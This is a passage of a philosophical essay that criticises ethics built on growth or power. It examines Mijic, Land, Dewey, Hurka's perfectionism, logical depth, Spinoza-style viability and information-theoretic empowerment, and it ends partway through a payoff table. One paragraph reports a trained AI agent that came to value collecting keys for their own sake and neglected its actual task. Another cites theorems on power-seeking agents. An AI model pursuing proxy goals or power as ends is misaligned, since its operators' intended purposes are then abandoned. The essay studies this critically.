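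After long thought, Mijic wrote in the comments that the criticism was largely correct. He accepted that finding universality compelling is itself a preference, which a person can reject, and he called the concept of objective morality nonsense. He thought one could probably still pick out some systems of value as "objectively canonical", meaning that something about reality makes them stand out, but asked who would care. He still thought the exercise was worthwhile because it gave definite form to a theme in transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. He called this theme "techno-worship" and said that Yudkowsky's criticism of his proposal therefore applied to the theme too.

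### In whose hands?

Carl objected that agents with opposite aims would each want only their own kind to become more capable. This objection did not depend on the meaning of "objective", and Mijic had answered it by considering each agent in isolation. In a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks*, two LessWrong readers came up with an example of why isolation matters so much.

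One reader described himself as a happiness maximiser. He would press a button that gave his future self free energy, because he would use the energy to make people happy. A happiness minimiser in control of the same button would leave it alone, because the energy would still go to the maximiser. He inferred that reversing an agent's goals reverses what it does. The other reader disagreed, and described two switches, A and B, as a counterexample. In the notation below, a capital letter means that someone has flipped that switch:

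- ab: +1
- aB: −1
- Ab: +3
- AB: −3

Suppose one agent decides whether to flip switch A, and then someone decides about B. The maximiser wants the highest number and the minimiser wants the lowest. Flipping A does no good or harm by itself, but it triples the stakes of the choice about B.

| Who controls A | Who controls B | Result of leaving A | Result of flipping A | Best choice for whoever controls A |
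|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Maximiser | +1 | +3 | Flip |
| Minimiser | Minimiser | −1 | −3 | Flip |
| Minimiser | Maximiser | +1 | +3 | Leave |
| Maximiser | Minimiser | −1 | −3 | Leave |

In the first two rows, agents with opposite goals both flip A, as the second reader had said, which looks like convergence. The first reader replied that both flip A only because reversing the agent's goals also reverses the goals of its future self, who will control B. If we reverse only the goals of the agent at A, as in the last two rows, that agent doesn't flip the switch. The second reader accepted the distinction but doubted it was the one Mijic had in mind.

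So each agent wants more power for itself and less for its opponent. Whether you should want a stranger to have more power depends on how likely they are to share your goal. Let *p* be the probability that whoever controls B shares it. Flipping A is then worth 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 3(2*p* − 1), and leaving it is worth 2*p* − 1. If *p* is 0.8, flipping is worth 1.8 and leaving it 0.6, so you should give the stranger more power, but you should not if *p* is 0.2. If *p* is one half, both are worth zero and you have no reason to prefer either. People often welcome each other's education and health partly because they expect others to want many of the same things they do.

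Turner and colleagues' theorems concern the options of a single agent, so they don't fill this gap. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally when an agent that seeks power would tend to take it away from others. An argument from usefulness could at most support agent-relative self-expansion ethics. If two agents want opposite things, usefulness gives neither a reason to promote growth wherever it occurs, so the agent-neutral version needs another argument.

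### Power that nobody will spend

Valuing power for its own sake changes an agent's behaviour even when there are no opponents. Suppose a hospital fund that exists only to treat patients has one unit of capability left, and could spend it to produce 4 units of health. If capability matters only as a means, the trustees should spend it, because it is worth nothing if it is never used. But if they value a unit of capability at 5 for its own sake, they would lose 5 to gain 4, so they will keep it and the patients will stay ill.

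This is different from ordinary saving. Suppose the fund doubles every year, a unit always buys the same amount of treatment, and all patients can wait. Trustees who care only about health may also save for years, because they can treat more people later, and from outside they might look identical for decades to trustees who value capability at 5. But the health trustees will spend everything in the fund's last year, while the others will spend nothing even then. Trustees who accepted growth as the *only* final value would still spend money on investments that made the fund grow, and might even treat patients who would later donate, but they would never treat a patient simply because she was ill.

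Some artificial agents already treat a means as an end in itself. Thorstad describes one that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It developed the goal of collecting keys alongside the goal of opening chests, and in environments with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Like Yudkowsky's driver, it kept doing something that was no longer useful. It acquired this goal through training, not through an argument about universal values. The agent was a simple system, and Thorstad expects systems trained on far more varied data to make such mistakes less often.

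Korsgaard's example of the frying pan suggests how people could value power for its own sake without ending up like this. Perhaps they can value it as they value the pan, as an end but only on condition that it is useful for something else. A retired surgeon might treasure her skill this way. However, someone who refuses to cook with the pan for fear of scratching it has forgotten the condition. And if power is valuable only when it is useful for health, knowledge or friendship, then those things must already be worth having, so power cannot be the good from which all others follow.

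### Did every end begin as a means?

Nick Land, the philosopher whose writing Verdon credits, has the best reply to Yudkowsky. He argues that every final value nature has produced grew out of an instrumental one. Appetite, sexual desire, love of children and concern for status all helped our ancestors to survive and leave descendants, and people now act on them without that aim in mind. If turning a means into an end is a mistake, then every human value rests on that mistake, including the ones on Frankena's list. Yudkowsky could not object to treating power as an end while approving of friendship, since friendship became an end in the same way. Land also concludes that the drives Omohundro described are the only real purposes.

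Land is right that an end can begin as a means. A man may take up running on his doctor's advice and come to love it. He isn't confused if he carries on after the doctor tells him he no longer needs to. Evolution is a less exact parallel because natural selection is not an agent, and a mother who loves her child did not first value the spread of her genes and then transfer that value to the child. Mijic, by contrast, was advising people who already have ends to deliberately turn the means to those ends into ends themselves. Still, Land only needs the claim that a final value can begin as a means, as running did for the man.

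The history doesn't settle whether the value is justified. A craving for sugar helped people when sweet food was scarce, and jealousy and hostility to strangers may have helped them too. If past usefulness were enough to make something good as an end, all of these would be good, and someone with diabetes would have no reason to resist her craving except that it conflicted with other cravings of equal standing. The history doesn't count against a value either, since it would count equally against love and friendship. It doesn't matter that the man began running on medical advice. To decide whether he should continue, we ask whether he enjoys it, what it does to his knees, and what else he could do with his mornings.

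Land's account of evolution also fits badly with his conclusion that the basic drives are the only real purposes. Couples who use contraception want sex and each other's company, but they deliberately prevent reproduction, the reason humans evolved these desires. Their purposes therefore differ from the function that produced them. Land could reply that selection will eventually favour agents that care only about survival and growth, but that is only a prediction about which agents will become common. It gives these couples no reason to change what they care about now.

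Land's argument works better as a claim that power is on a par with other values. If no human value has a nobler origin than any other, then we can't rule out power as an end just because it began as a means. That would justify putting power on Frankena's list, but it is already there. To make power the foundation of ethics, Land would have to say that everything else on the list is good only because it adds to somebody's power. But power seemed special because it is useful for so many other ends, and if those ends don't matter in themselves, its usefulness for them is no reason to value it.

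## Is growth good whatever it is used for?

In lectures published in 1920, the American philosopher John Dewey wrote that "growth itself is the only moral 'end'". He was attacking the idea that morality consists in pursuing one fixed goal, such as happiness, because philosophers had argued about the right goal for two thousand years without settling it. Dewey thought that what is good depends on what is wrong in a particular situation. For someone who is ill, the good is an improvement in health, which in that situation is as final a good as any other. On this view, a man is good if he is getting better, however bad he has been, and bad if he is getting worse. By growth, Dewey meant this kind of improvement, not the accumulation of power that interested Mijic and Land.

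Dewey's account leaves the direction of growth open. A person must get better in some respect, and Dewey had given up the fixed ends that other philosophers use to decide which respects matter. An objector used the example of a burglar who becomes an expert through practice. The burglar has grown, so if growth is the only moral end, he seems to have done well morally.

### Dewey's reply and a gifted burglar

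Dewey, in *Experience & Education* (1938), replies that growth in one direction counts only if it promotes growth in general. He asks whether a burglar's development leads him towards new opportunities and interests or shuts him off from them, but leaves the answer to his audience. He applies the same test to schools. Drill may make a pupil quick and accurate but less able to handle an unfamiliar problem. A spoilt child learns to expect other people to cater to his whims, and then avoids situations that call for effort. Dewey calls such experiences "miseducative" because they arrest or distort later growth.

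Many burglars would fail this test, because having to hide their work from their neighbours and perhaps spending years in prison limits their further growth. But a burglar could pass it if he never got caught and each skill he learned led him to others. He might study electronics to defeat alarms, get fit by climbing drainpipes, and learn Dutch and art history so that he could sell stolen paintings in Amsterdam. His growth would promote further growth at least as well as an accountant's does.

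Dewey could answer that he was concerned with everyone's growth, not just the burglar's. In 1920 he proposed judging institutions by what they contribute to the all-round growth of every member of society, and burglary usually takes things that people could have used to grow. But suppose the burglar robs an idle heir, who then has to take a job and learns more in a year at work than in the previous ten years. Both men have grown, but most people would still say that the burglar wronged the heir.

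Dewey also appeals to the quality of experience. He thinks democracy is preferable to fascism because it gives more people a better quality of experience. He distinguishes two aspects of quality: how agreeable an experience is at the time and how it influences later experiences. If agreeableness matters in its own right, growth is not the only end. If only the influence on later experiences matters, the gifted burglar's growth still counts as good.

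The test may also exclude growth that most people admire. A girl who practises the violin for six hours a day gives up many other things she could have become. Dewey accepts that anyone who enters a profession becomes relatively immune to influences that would have mattered in another, so he can't require growth to close off nothing. He needs a way to weigh the avenues a skill opens against those it closes, but he doesn't give one. The test may also exclude a dying man's learning a Schubert song, because he can't build on it, but that doesn't seem to make learning it worthless.

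### Hurka's perfectionism

Perfectionists address the burglar case by specifying which capacities are good to develop. Spinoza measured perfection only by the power of acting. Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) contains a much more detailed account, which starts from human nature.

Following the philosopher Dale Dorsey, von Kriegstein, in *Perfection and Success* (2024), divides theories of this kind into three parts:

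- The perfection principle: if a human being develops and exercises a capacity that is central to human nature, this is good for them.
- An account of which capacities are central.
- An account of what it is to develop and exercise them.

Only the principle contains a value judgment. Perfectionists who want to derive the human good from human nature have to work out the other two parts without asking what is worth doing.

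Hurka takes the central capacities to be essential properties, meaning those that a human being could not exist without, rather than capacities that only humans have. Uniqueness is a poor test of which capacities are central, since as far as we know only humans forge banknotes, and algebra would be no less worth learning if biologists discovered another species that does it. But some essential properties, such as taking up space, are shared with stones, so Hurka keeps only those that depend on our being living things. In his view these are the working of the body, the theoretical rationality we use in forming beliefs, and the practical rationality we use in forming and carrying out plans.

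On Hurka's account, a person exercises theoretical rationality to a high degree by having many true and justified beliefs that relate to each other in complex ways. He ranks a belief higher the more of the world it covers and the more of the person's other beliefs it explains. Someone who counts the tiles in every London Underground station acquires many true beliefs, but they explain nothing else she knows. If she learns about plate tectonics, she can explain earthquakes, mountain ranges and the distribution of fossils. Hurka ranks plans similarly, placing running a hospital above tying one's shoelaces.

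Hurka's theory is agent-neutral. Haji (2010) explains in *Consequentialist Perfectionism* that the theory's fundamental principle requires us to promote the greatest development of all humans. What this requires depends on how we add one person's development to another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple method, on which a life with twice as much perfection has twice the value, and a complex one, on which the same gain counts for more the higher a person has already risen. Suppose a teacher can raise one of two pupils by one level, and the pupils are at levels 2 and 4. On the simple method, her choice makes no difference. The complex method favors helping the stronger pupil. If the value of a life were the square of its level, for example, helping the weaker pupil would add 5 (from 4 to 9), while helping the stronger one would add 9 (from 16 to 25).

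### Worthless capacities

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1999 that a theory like Hurka's fails by its own standards. One of his examples is producing elaborate sweat-stains. Sweating is part of how the human body works, and a person could presumably get better at making patterns with sweat, but this wouldn't make anyone's life better. Von Kriegstein adds that scientists might find that discriminating against perceived outsiders is a central human capacity, which Bergson's account of closed morality makes easy to believe. Rationality may not be essential in Hurka's sense, since some people are born with brain damage so severe that they never reason.

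It would be circular for a perfectionist to say that sweat-stains and hostility to strangers don't belong to human nature, in the relevant sense, because they aren't worth developing. George Sher, himself a perfectionist, recognised that he could not say that an activity is valuable because it exercises a fundamental capacity and also that the capacity is fundamental because exercising it is valuable.

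Dorsey doubts that facts about human nature influence our judgments of value at all. Suppose we learned for certain that hostility to strangers is essential to being human. Someone who really accepted the perfection principle would feel some pressure to conclude that developing this hostility is good for us. Dorsey thinks that no such discovery would change our minds about what is good for people. In *Problems for Perfectionism* (2016), Gwen Bradford defends perfectionism against a version of this objection.

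Dorsey may have exaggerated, because facts about a creature's nature do sometimes change people's minds. Someone who learns that a collie needs to run for hours may decide that a city flat is a bad home for it, and evidence about how much humans need company has turned people against solitary confinement. But a collie that can't run is distressed, and so are most prisoners in isolation. If the collie were content to lie on the sofa, far fewer people would worry about it neglecting its nature. Such facts seem to persuade us mainly when they concern what makes a creature suffer.

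### Growth without welfare

A violinist may play better every year and still be miserable. If developing one's capacities is the only good, her misery makes her life worse only to the extent that it holds back her development. Suppose a drug would cure her constant back pain and leave her other abilities unchanged, but make her playing very slightly less precise. Anyone who valued only her development would have to advise her not to take it.

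Von Kriegstein finds three responses among perfectionists. One, which Robert Adams and others give, is to accept that pleasure as such has no value. They could say the same about being free of pain, but few people in pain would agree. Another is pluralism, which Hurka has since adopted. On this view, knowledge and achievement are good because they develop human nature, and pleasure is good for some other reason. This gives the right answer about the violinist, but it makes growth one good among several, as on Frankena's list.

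Bradford and Richard Kraut adjust the theory to account for the value of at least some pleasures. One way is to count the ability to enjoy things among the central human capacities, so that the violinist has neglected part of her nature. However, the ability to suffer seems just as central. A person who learned to feel every ache more keenly would be developing that ability, but we wouldn't think this was good for her. If a perfectionist explains that we should develop enjoyment because it feels good and suffering feels bad, then how things feel determines which capacities are worth developing.

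Hurka's answer is different because he rejects the concept of well-being and asks only what is good, not what is good for someone. On his view, the violinist's life might be excellent without being good for her. Many people admire lives like this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the best life in this sense may require giving up some of one's well-being for other people or other goods. But this doesn't show that her pain is unimportant. Someone can admire her playing and still think it would be better, and not only for her, if her back stopped hurting.

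An agent with no experiences is a harder test. If a drilling company learns to drill twice as deep and no person or animal is better off, it is difficult to say for whom things have improved. Hurka's theory covers only human beings, so he need not call this growth good. Those who want to call it good could follow philosophers who think that great achievements in science and art have value beyond their effect on anybody's life. They would be saying that the company's new ability is good without being good for anyone. The claim that some things are good in this way is defensible, and some people would apply it to a cathedral that nobody will see again. The company is a much less convincing example, because people admire a cathedral for its beauty, whereas the company can only do more than it could before.

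### Growth that serves cruelty

A torturer may know a great deal about anatomy and psychology and use both to carry out intricate plans. By Hurka's measures, he has developed his theoretical and practical rationality. Von Kriegstein therefore thinks a straightforward perfectionist may have to count sophisticated torture, among other activities, as good.

Hurka can still condemn the torturer, because his principle covers everyone's development and the victims lose much more than the torturer gains. But on his view, the torturer's skill is good and partly makes up for the harm. If two torturers do equal harm, one with a complicated technique that took years to master and the other with a club, the first has produced the better outcome. Most people would say that the skill has no value here, or that it makes the crime worse.

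One remedy is to make morality part of perfection. Hurka's article in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) describes egoistic perfectionists who count exercising moral virtues such as justice and benevolence as part of each person's own good. On this view, a cruel man neglects part of his own perfection, however clever he is. (In 1993 Hurka himself rejected the traditional view that perfection necessarily involves acting morally.) But people have a capacity for spite as well as for benevolence, and both improve with practice. Anyone who says only benevolence belongs to our perfection needs a reason, and the obvious one is that benevolence helps people and spite hurts them.

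The victim's suffering is a problem for perfectionists too. They can't fully explain why it is bad by pointing out that torture stops her from thinking and making plans, because a general anaesthetic does that too. If that loss were all that made torture bad for her, a victim who still managed to think would be better off than an unconscious patient, because she would be exercising her rationality more. Perfectionists therefore need to explain how something can be bad in itself, and not just a lack of something good.

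Bradford's solution, which she calls tripartite perfectionism, relies on the idea that our capacities have goals. The goal of theoretical rationality is knowledge, or whatever the best state of belief is, and the opposite of that goal is false belief. The goal of practical rationality is achievement, and its opposite is failure. A person in dreamless sleep reaches neither the goals nor their opposites, while someone who reasons her way to a false belief ends up with something bad. Fletcher (2022), in *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, considers this an improvement on earlier attempts but argues that it doesn't explain all the pains that are bad for those who feel them. A headache, for example, needn't involve a false belief or a failed plan, so a perfectionist has to find some other capacity whose goal it defeats.

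These goals don't count against the torturer, whose beliefs are true and whose plans succeed. Sher describes the goal of practical rationality differently, as deciding according to one's weightiest combination of reasons. The torturer fails by this standard if his reasons against torturing outweigh his reasons for it. That seems the right verdict, but Sher can reach it only if the victim's pain gives the torturer a weighty reason to stop, whether or not stopping develops anyone's capacities.

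### Growth or the principle of selection?

Bradford thinks perfectionism's main advantage over other theories is that it gives a unified explanation of what is good for us. Philosophers who only list knowledge, achievement and friendship don't explain what these have in common, but a perfectionist can say that they all develop human nature. Von Kriegstein replies that perfectionists arrive at a plausible list only because they consult such a list while choosing the details of their theory. He argues that this is true even of achievement, which most philosophers consider one of the easiest cases for perfectionism.

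Von Kriegstein imagines two equally strong candidates applying to the University of Southern California a year apart. The university admits the first but rejects the second because it has set aside unusually many places for rowers that year. Both women have developed and exercised their capacities equally well, but only the first has achieved her goal. If her success makes her life go better in that respect, its value must come from something other than developed capacities. A perfectionist could reply, as Sher and Bradford do, that fully exercising a capacity includes reaching its goal, but he suspects that perfectionists say so because they already believe success is better than failure. He doesn't claim to have refuted perfectionism. Someone with independent grounds for accepting the perfection principle may adjust the rest of the theory to fit this case, but can't then cite the fit as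 evidence for the principle.

His criticism applies to any theory that counts only some kinds of growth. We can write the value of an agent's growth as a weighted sum,

V = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …

where each *g* is the amount by which one capacity has grown and each *w* is how much growth of that kind matters. In the plainest version of self-expansion ethics every weight is 1, and progress in burglary counts as much as the same amount of progress in medicine. Anyone who rejects this must make the weights unequal. Growth still has a role, since a doctor who learns twice as much medicine adds twice as much value. But the amounts of growth can't explain the weights, and if the weight for torture is negative, then the more skilful the torturer becomes, the worse things are.

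Growth remains the foundation only if growth also sets the weights. Dewey's test does this, because it ranks each kind of growth by the further growth it leads to, but it gives the gifted burglar a high weight. Hurka's criterion sets the weights by human nature, which may give Kitcher's sweat-stains a positive weight. A philosopher can reduce these weights to zero by arguing that burglary wrongs people and sweat-stains are worthless. But she then relies on a standard of right and worth that does not come from growth, and that standard is the real foundation of her ethics.

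## What exactly should grow, and can it be measured?

Anyone who adds up an agent's growth, whatever the weights, assumes that growth is a quantity. A violinist who learns a concerto has grown, and so has a firm that buys a second lorry, but a self-expansion ethicist needs a common unit to compare them. Writers have proposed at least four quantities that could supply one: the energy or resources an agent controls, its organised complexity, its ability to persist and the range of its influence.

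### Energy and resources

Energy is the easiest of the four to measure, and the idea of basing ethics on free energy is much older than Verdon's version. Vidal and Delahaye, in *Universal Ethics*, cite a 1912 book by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald as a source for "thermoethics", whose central principle is to make the most of free energy and avoid needless waste. But there are several ways to measure the energy of an agent or object, and each gives some odd rankings.

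Measured by the free energy it contains, a human body ranks below a vat of nitroglycerine, as the physicist Bennett points out in *Complexity in the Universe*. Ecologists sometimes use "emergy" (with an "m"), the solar energy that went into making a thing. This ranks living systems and technologies highly, but also an aluminium ingot, because smelting takes so much power. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson uses the rate at which energy flows through a system, divided by its mass. His measure applies to everything from galaxies to industrial societies, but it scores a painting at zero because no energy flows through it.

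Energy use also fails as a measure of capability. Vidal and Delahaye note that a modern microprocessor performs about a million times as many operations per unit of energy as a computer from forty years earlier. If a company switches to machines that do the same work on a tenth of the electricity, it has shrunk by any measure of energy use, even though it can do everything it could before and has money left over. Ostwald's principle avoids this mistake because it is about using energy well, not using a lot of it. But to apply it, we need to know what counts as using energy well, which we can't learn by counting joules.

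### Logical depth

Vidal and Delahaye prefer to measure organised complexity. An older measure from computer science, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object encoded as a string of zeros and ones. Random strings score highest, so a page of random letters counts as more complex than a page of *Hamlet*. A million coin tosses, for example, contain no pattern that would shorten the program, so it has to list them all.

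Charles Bennett instead proposed measuring the work needed to produce the object. His measure, logical depth, is roughly the running time of the shortest program that produces it.

| Object | Shortest program | Its length | Its running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal, or a row of zeros | Print one pattern over and over | Short | Short |
| Sequence of coin tosses | Print the whole list | Long | Short |
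| Fossil | Work through something like the evolution that led to it | Much shorter than a full list of its details | Very long |

The crystal is shallow because it is so simple, and the coin tosses are shallow because they have no structure to work out. A fossil is deep because it is hard to explain except as the product of a long history. Age alone doesn't make something deep. A rock may have lain in the ground for a billion years, but if a computer could simulate its ageing quickly, the rock is shallow because little happened to it in that time.

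The rough definition is unstable because a program only slightly longer than the shortest one may run much faster. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett therefore calls an object *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than time *d* is at least *s* bits longer than necessary. The extra bits are assumptions made just to fit the case. If *s* is 20, supposing that the object arose faster than *d* is like supposing that a fair coin came up tails 20 times in a row, which happens about once in a million tries.

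Bennett proved that depth obeys a "slow growth law", which means that a fast process has only a low probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one. Adding one bacterium to a flask of sterile nutrient makes the flask much deeper at once, because the bacterium already carries the evidence of a long evolution. The flask then gets hardly any deeper as the bacterium multiplies into billions.

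### An ethics of organised complexity

Vidal and Delahaye treat organised complexity, measured by logical depth, as an intrinsic value that any intelligent being could recognise. They derive three imperatives from it:

- Preserve the organised complexity that exists.
- Augment it.
- Recursively promote it, by supporting whatever preserves and augments it.

A composer who writes a new piece increases organised complexity. Recording the piece makes it less likely to disappear, founding a music library protects the recording, and supporting a government that funds libraries protects the library. Vidal and Delahaye think their imperatives explain why people value living things, works of art, scientific theories and cities, and why killing is wrong.

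Copies are a special problem because a second copy of a deep object adds almost no depth. Suppose a library owns two copies of a book that has a depth of 100 in some unit. On what Vidal and Delahaye call the global conception, we measure the library as a whole and get about 100. On the additive conception, we measure each copy separately and get a total of 200, so making many photocopies would count as a great achievement. The global conception explains why destroying the last copy of a book is much worse than destroying one of a hundred, and why an endangered species deserves special care.

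But the global conception has trouble accounting for the value of each person. Bennett holds that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of the biosphere's long history, so most of what makes one human being deep is also present in every other. When one person dies, the total falls only by what was unique to her. Vidal and Delahaye rightly say that each person's genes, learning and experiences are unique, but this makes her death bad only to the extent that she differed from everyone else. They also describe egalitarian, elitist and other ways to distribute complexity, but do not choose among them.

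Death is a problem for this measure even when the person has no near-copies. Bennett lists a dead body, along with a book and a fossil, among things that are complex although they do nothing. A person who has just died has nearly the same structure as a minute earlier, and an embalmer could preserve much of it. Vidal and Delahaye can reply that the dead create nothing new, so killing violates their second and third imperatives. But this reply makes it hard to explain what is wrong with killing a hermit who would have created nothing.

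Depth can also come from pointless work. Vidal and Delahaye cite the blockchain, the shared record of Bitcoin payments, as an example of a link between logical depth and intrinsic value. Computers add to this record by guessing numbers until one satisfies a rule, which makes the record hard to fake. If depth were good in itself, the guessing would be worth doing even for a currency that nobody used.

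Measuring depth is harder still. Bennett says that proving an object deep takes exponential effort, and that nobody can prove an object shallow. He thinks the second million digits of pi may be deep, but this is unproven. Vidal and Delahaye simply give the first million as an example of a deep string. They also list the prime numbers as deep, yet say it is now right to delete large tables of primes because computers can regenerate them quickly. A short, fast program for the primes is good evidence that the tables were never very deep.

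Vidal and Delahaye answer that Kolmogorov complexity is also impossible to compute in general, but scientists use approximations of it and may find similar ones for depth. Even a good approximation would not settle where an object's history begins. They ask whether a person's history starts at her birth, her parents' birth or the origin of life, and give no answer.

### Capacity to persist

A dead body no longer maintains itself, so a measure of self-maintenance would at least distinguish it from a living one. Yamaki and Churiki (2026), in *Conatus as Viability*, reconstruct Spinoza's ethics around such a measure. They write P(x, t) for a system's viability, its capacity to hold together and persist when it is in state x at time t, and translate his main terms as follows:

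- Power is P itself.
- Joy is a rise in P (dP/dt > 0), and sadness is a fall.
- Conatus is the condition E[dP/dt] ≥ 0, which means that the system's expected viability is not falling.
- An adequate idea is a model of the world whose greater accuracy raises expected viability.
- A system is free if its way of maximising future viability stays the same when outside conditions disturb it.

In one proposal, a group's viability is the sum of its members' viabilities plus a term for each relationship, which is positive if the two members strengthen each other and negative if they are antagonistic. Virtue consists in raising this total. This gives a clear reading of Spinoza's claim that reasonable people are useful to one another.

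As a measure of growth, P ranks robust things highly. A diamond, which may keep its structure for billions of years, would score higher than a research team that may break up when its grant ends. The conatus condition also doesn't require growth. It requires the change in P to be "≥ 0", not "> 0", so P can stay constant forever. Spinoza had trouble getting from persevering to increasing one's power, and writing his principle as an inequality makes that gap easy to see. Yamaki and Churiki get growth from the separate idea that a good life is a path towards higher viability.

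Yamaki and Churiki also claim that the conatus condition must hold for anything to exist at all. But people commonly live for decades after their health begins to decline, expecting it to decline further. If the condition did hold for everything that exists, it couldn't distinguish good conduct from bad, because nothing could violate it. They say elsewhere that expected viability falls when a system acts destructively, which implies that existing things can violate the condition. It can't be both a standard of conduct and a condition of existence.

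The time over which we calculate the expectation matters too. Yamaki and Churiki suggest a short one, but a heart operation makes a patient less likely to survive the next hour and more likely to survive the next ten years.

They give no procedure for measuring P. For a learning machine, they say a programmer might compute it from survival, structural integrity or goal satisfaction, but these can diverge, as when a soldier dies holding a bridge but may have achieved his goal. They also connect their account with the free-energy principle in neuroscience, which holds that living systems persist by minimising surprise. (Free energy here is a statistical quantity, not the fuel that Ostwald and Verdon had in mind.) But their formula for this minimises −P, which is the same as maximising P, and has no term for surprise. The connection may still be real, but the formula doesn't establish it or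 provide a way to measure viability.

### Range of influence

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of influence that can be calculated exactly in simple cases. They noticed that states seek power, people seek money and chimpanzees seek rank, and that each of these gives its owner more options. They wanted one quantity behind all such examples, and called it empowerment.

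They treat an agent's actions as messages that it sends to its own later observations. If its later observations reveal a lot about what it did, it had a lot of influence over them. Formally,

empowerment = max I(A; S)

where A is a sequence of *n* actions, S is what the agent's sensor shows *n* steps later, and I(A; S) is the average number of bits of information that S gives about A. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions. Engineers call this the capacity of a communication channel. It depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does or wants.

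An agent with a hundred possible actions whose results all look the same to it has zero empowerment. If it can reliably bring about either of two states that it can tell apart, it has one bit. When chance plays no role, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can produce and tell apart.

Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on a square grid that can see its own position. At each step it can stay where it is or move one cell left, right, forward or back. There are 25 possible sequences of two actions, but many end in the same place. On an open floor, the agent can reach its own cell, four cells one step away and eight cells two steps away. Walls reduce the number of cells it can reach, because an agent that walks into a wall stays put.

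| Starting position | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 | log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits |
| Middle of a long corridor one cell wide | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits |

Freedom of movement therefore scores high on empowerment, without anyone deciding in advance that corners are bad. In principle, we can also compare the empowerment of a bacterium in sugar with that of a person with savings, because both are measured in bits.

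An agent's empowerment depends on what it perceives. With five steps on an open floor, the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives it 5.93 bits of empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push. When the agent could see the box, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because it could now control two positions. When it couldn't see the box, its empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere. By this measure, a woman who saves a stranger's life with an anonymous letter, and never hears about it, has no influence on whether he lives.

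An agent can also raise its score with useless abilities. In a companion paper, *Empowerment*, Klyubin and colleagues imagine a creature that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash of light that it sees. Natural selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful. Bits measure how many different outcomes an agent can bring about, not how much those outcomes matter. Someone who can paint her office any of sixteen colours has four bits of influence over it, while a doctor who can only give or withhold a life-saving injection has one bit of influence over whether the patient lives.

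Researchers also have to decide what the score should include. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" selects the parts of the future that the agent seeks to control, so a different sensor can give the same agent a different score. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) considers an agent that can watch what happens as it acts, and counts the agent's whole path, not just its endpoint. Counting whole paths on the open grid would make all 25 sequences distinguishable and raise the two-step score from 3.70 to 4.64 bits.

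Empowerment is hard to calculate for anything more complicated than a grid. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard algorithm as too slow for a working robot and proposes a faster approximation. Nobody could calculate a person's empowerment over the next ten years, but a small model shows what the calculation would involve. Yamaki and Churiki do not show this for P.

Klyubin and colleagues, who invented empowerment, did not present it as the basic good. They sum it up as advice to keep your options open, everything else being equal. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*, call it a proxy for being prepared, which is itself a proxy for success in surviving and reproducing. They see it as a guide for animals and artificial agents when no specific goal is available, and some researchers now train AI systems on it. Making empowerment the foundation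 of ethics would mean valuing the proxy for its own sake, as Yudkowsky's driver valued travel.

### Burning the library

Suppose snow has cut off a village that has run out of firewood. Its library holds the only copies of several thousand books. If the villagers don't burn them, everyone will be cold, and the chance that somebody dies this month will be 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent. What should they do if growth is the basic good?

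| Quantity | Likely verdict | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Burn, because more energy flows through the village | Counting stored energy, which is gone once the books are ash |
| Organised complexity | Keep, because nobody can quickly recreate the books | Copies elsewhere, on the global conception |
| Capacity to persist | Burn, because the villagers are more likely to survive the month | Looking decades ahead, if the books teach medicine or farming |
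| Range of influence | Keep, because the villagers can still read the books, or burn them later | Cold so severe that nobody can leave bed |

The villagers could know every relevant fact about the books, the weather and their own health and still not know which choice produced more growth. Each quantity also has different versions that give conflicting results.

### Can the choice stay open?

Fae Initiative's *Possibility Space Ethics* (2025), a self-published proposal, makes the basic good an expanding "possibility space", which includes options, autonomy, complexity and new information. It suggests simple estimates, such as counting a person's options over time, but leaves a workable measure to future research. Easy cases don't need one. For example, teaching a child to read gives her more options and lets her produce more new information, so we don't need to know which matters more.

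Vidal and Delahaye would say that every ethical theory faces difficulties like this. Someone who values happiness also has to measure it and to choose between raising the total and raising the average. This is a good defence against the complaint that depth is hard to calculate, but a self-expansion ethicist who hasn't chosen a quantity doesn't yet know what to calculate. A hedonist who can't say exactly how much she enjoyed an opera still knows that she is estimating pleasure, although hedonists have the same problem to the extent that they disagree about what pleasure is.

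She could say that an action is better if it raises at least one of the four quantities and lowers none. This rule is modest and consistent, but she can't use it to decide the library case or any other in which the quantities conflict. She could combine them in a weighted sum, but she would need to know how many bits of influence are worth one book's depth. She might adopt whichever measure would lead people to grow the most if they followed it. But she can't tell which measure that is until she has a way to measure growth, and people who aim at one of the quantities will tend to score highest on that quantity.

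She could also use depth to explain why the books matter and persistence to explain why the villagers matter, and then ask which loss would be worse. But she would then be deciding by something other than growth, as with the unequal weights for medicine and burglary.

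## Can an ethics of one's own growth protect other people?

The same cold threatened all the villagers with the library, but in other situations one agent can grow by taking from another. On an agent-relative version of self-expansion ethics, where each agent should promote its own growth, the second agent's only protection is that it may be useful to the first. The numbers below illustrate how much protection that gives. They represent the capability that two agents gain from dealing with each other.

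| What happens | One agent gains | The other gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cooperate | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| They fight as equals | 2 | 2 | 4 |
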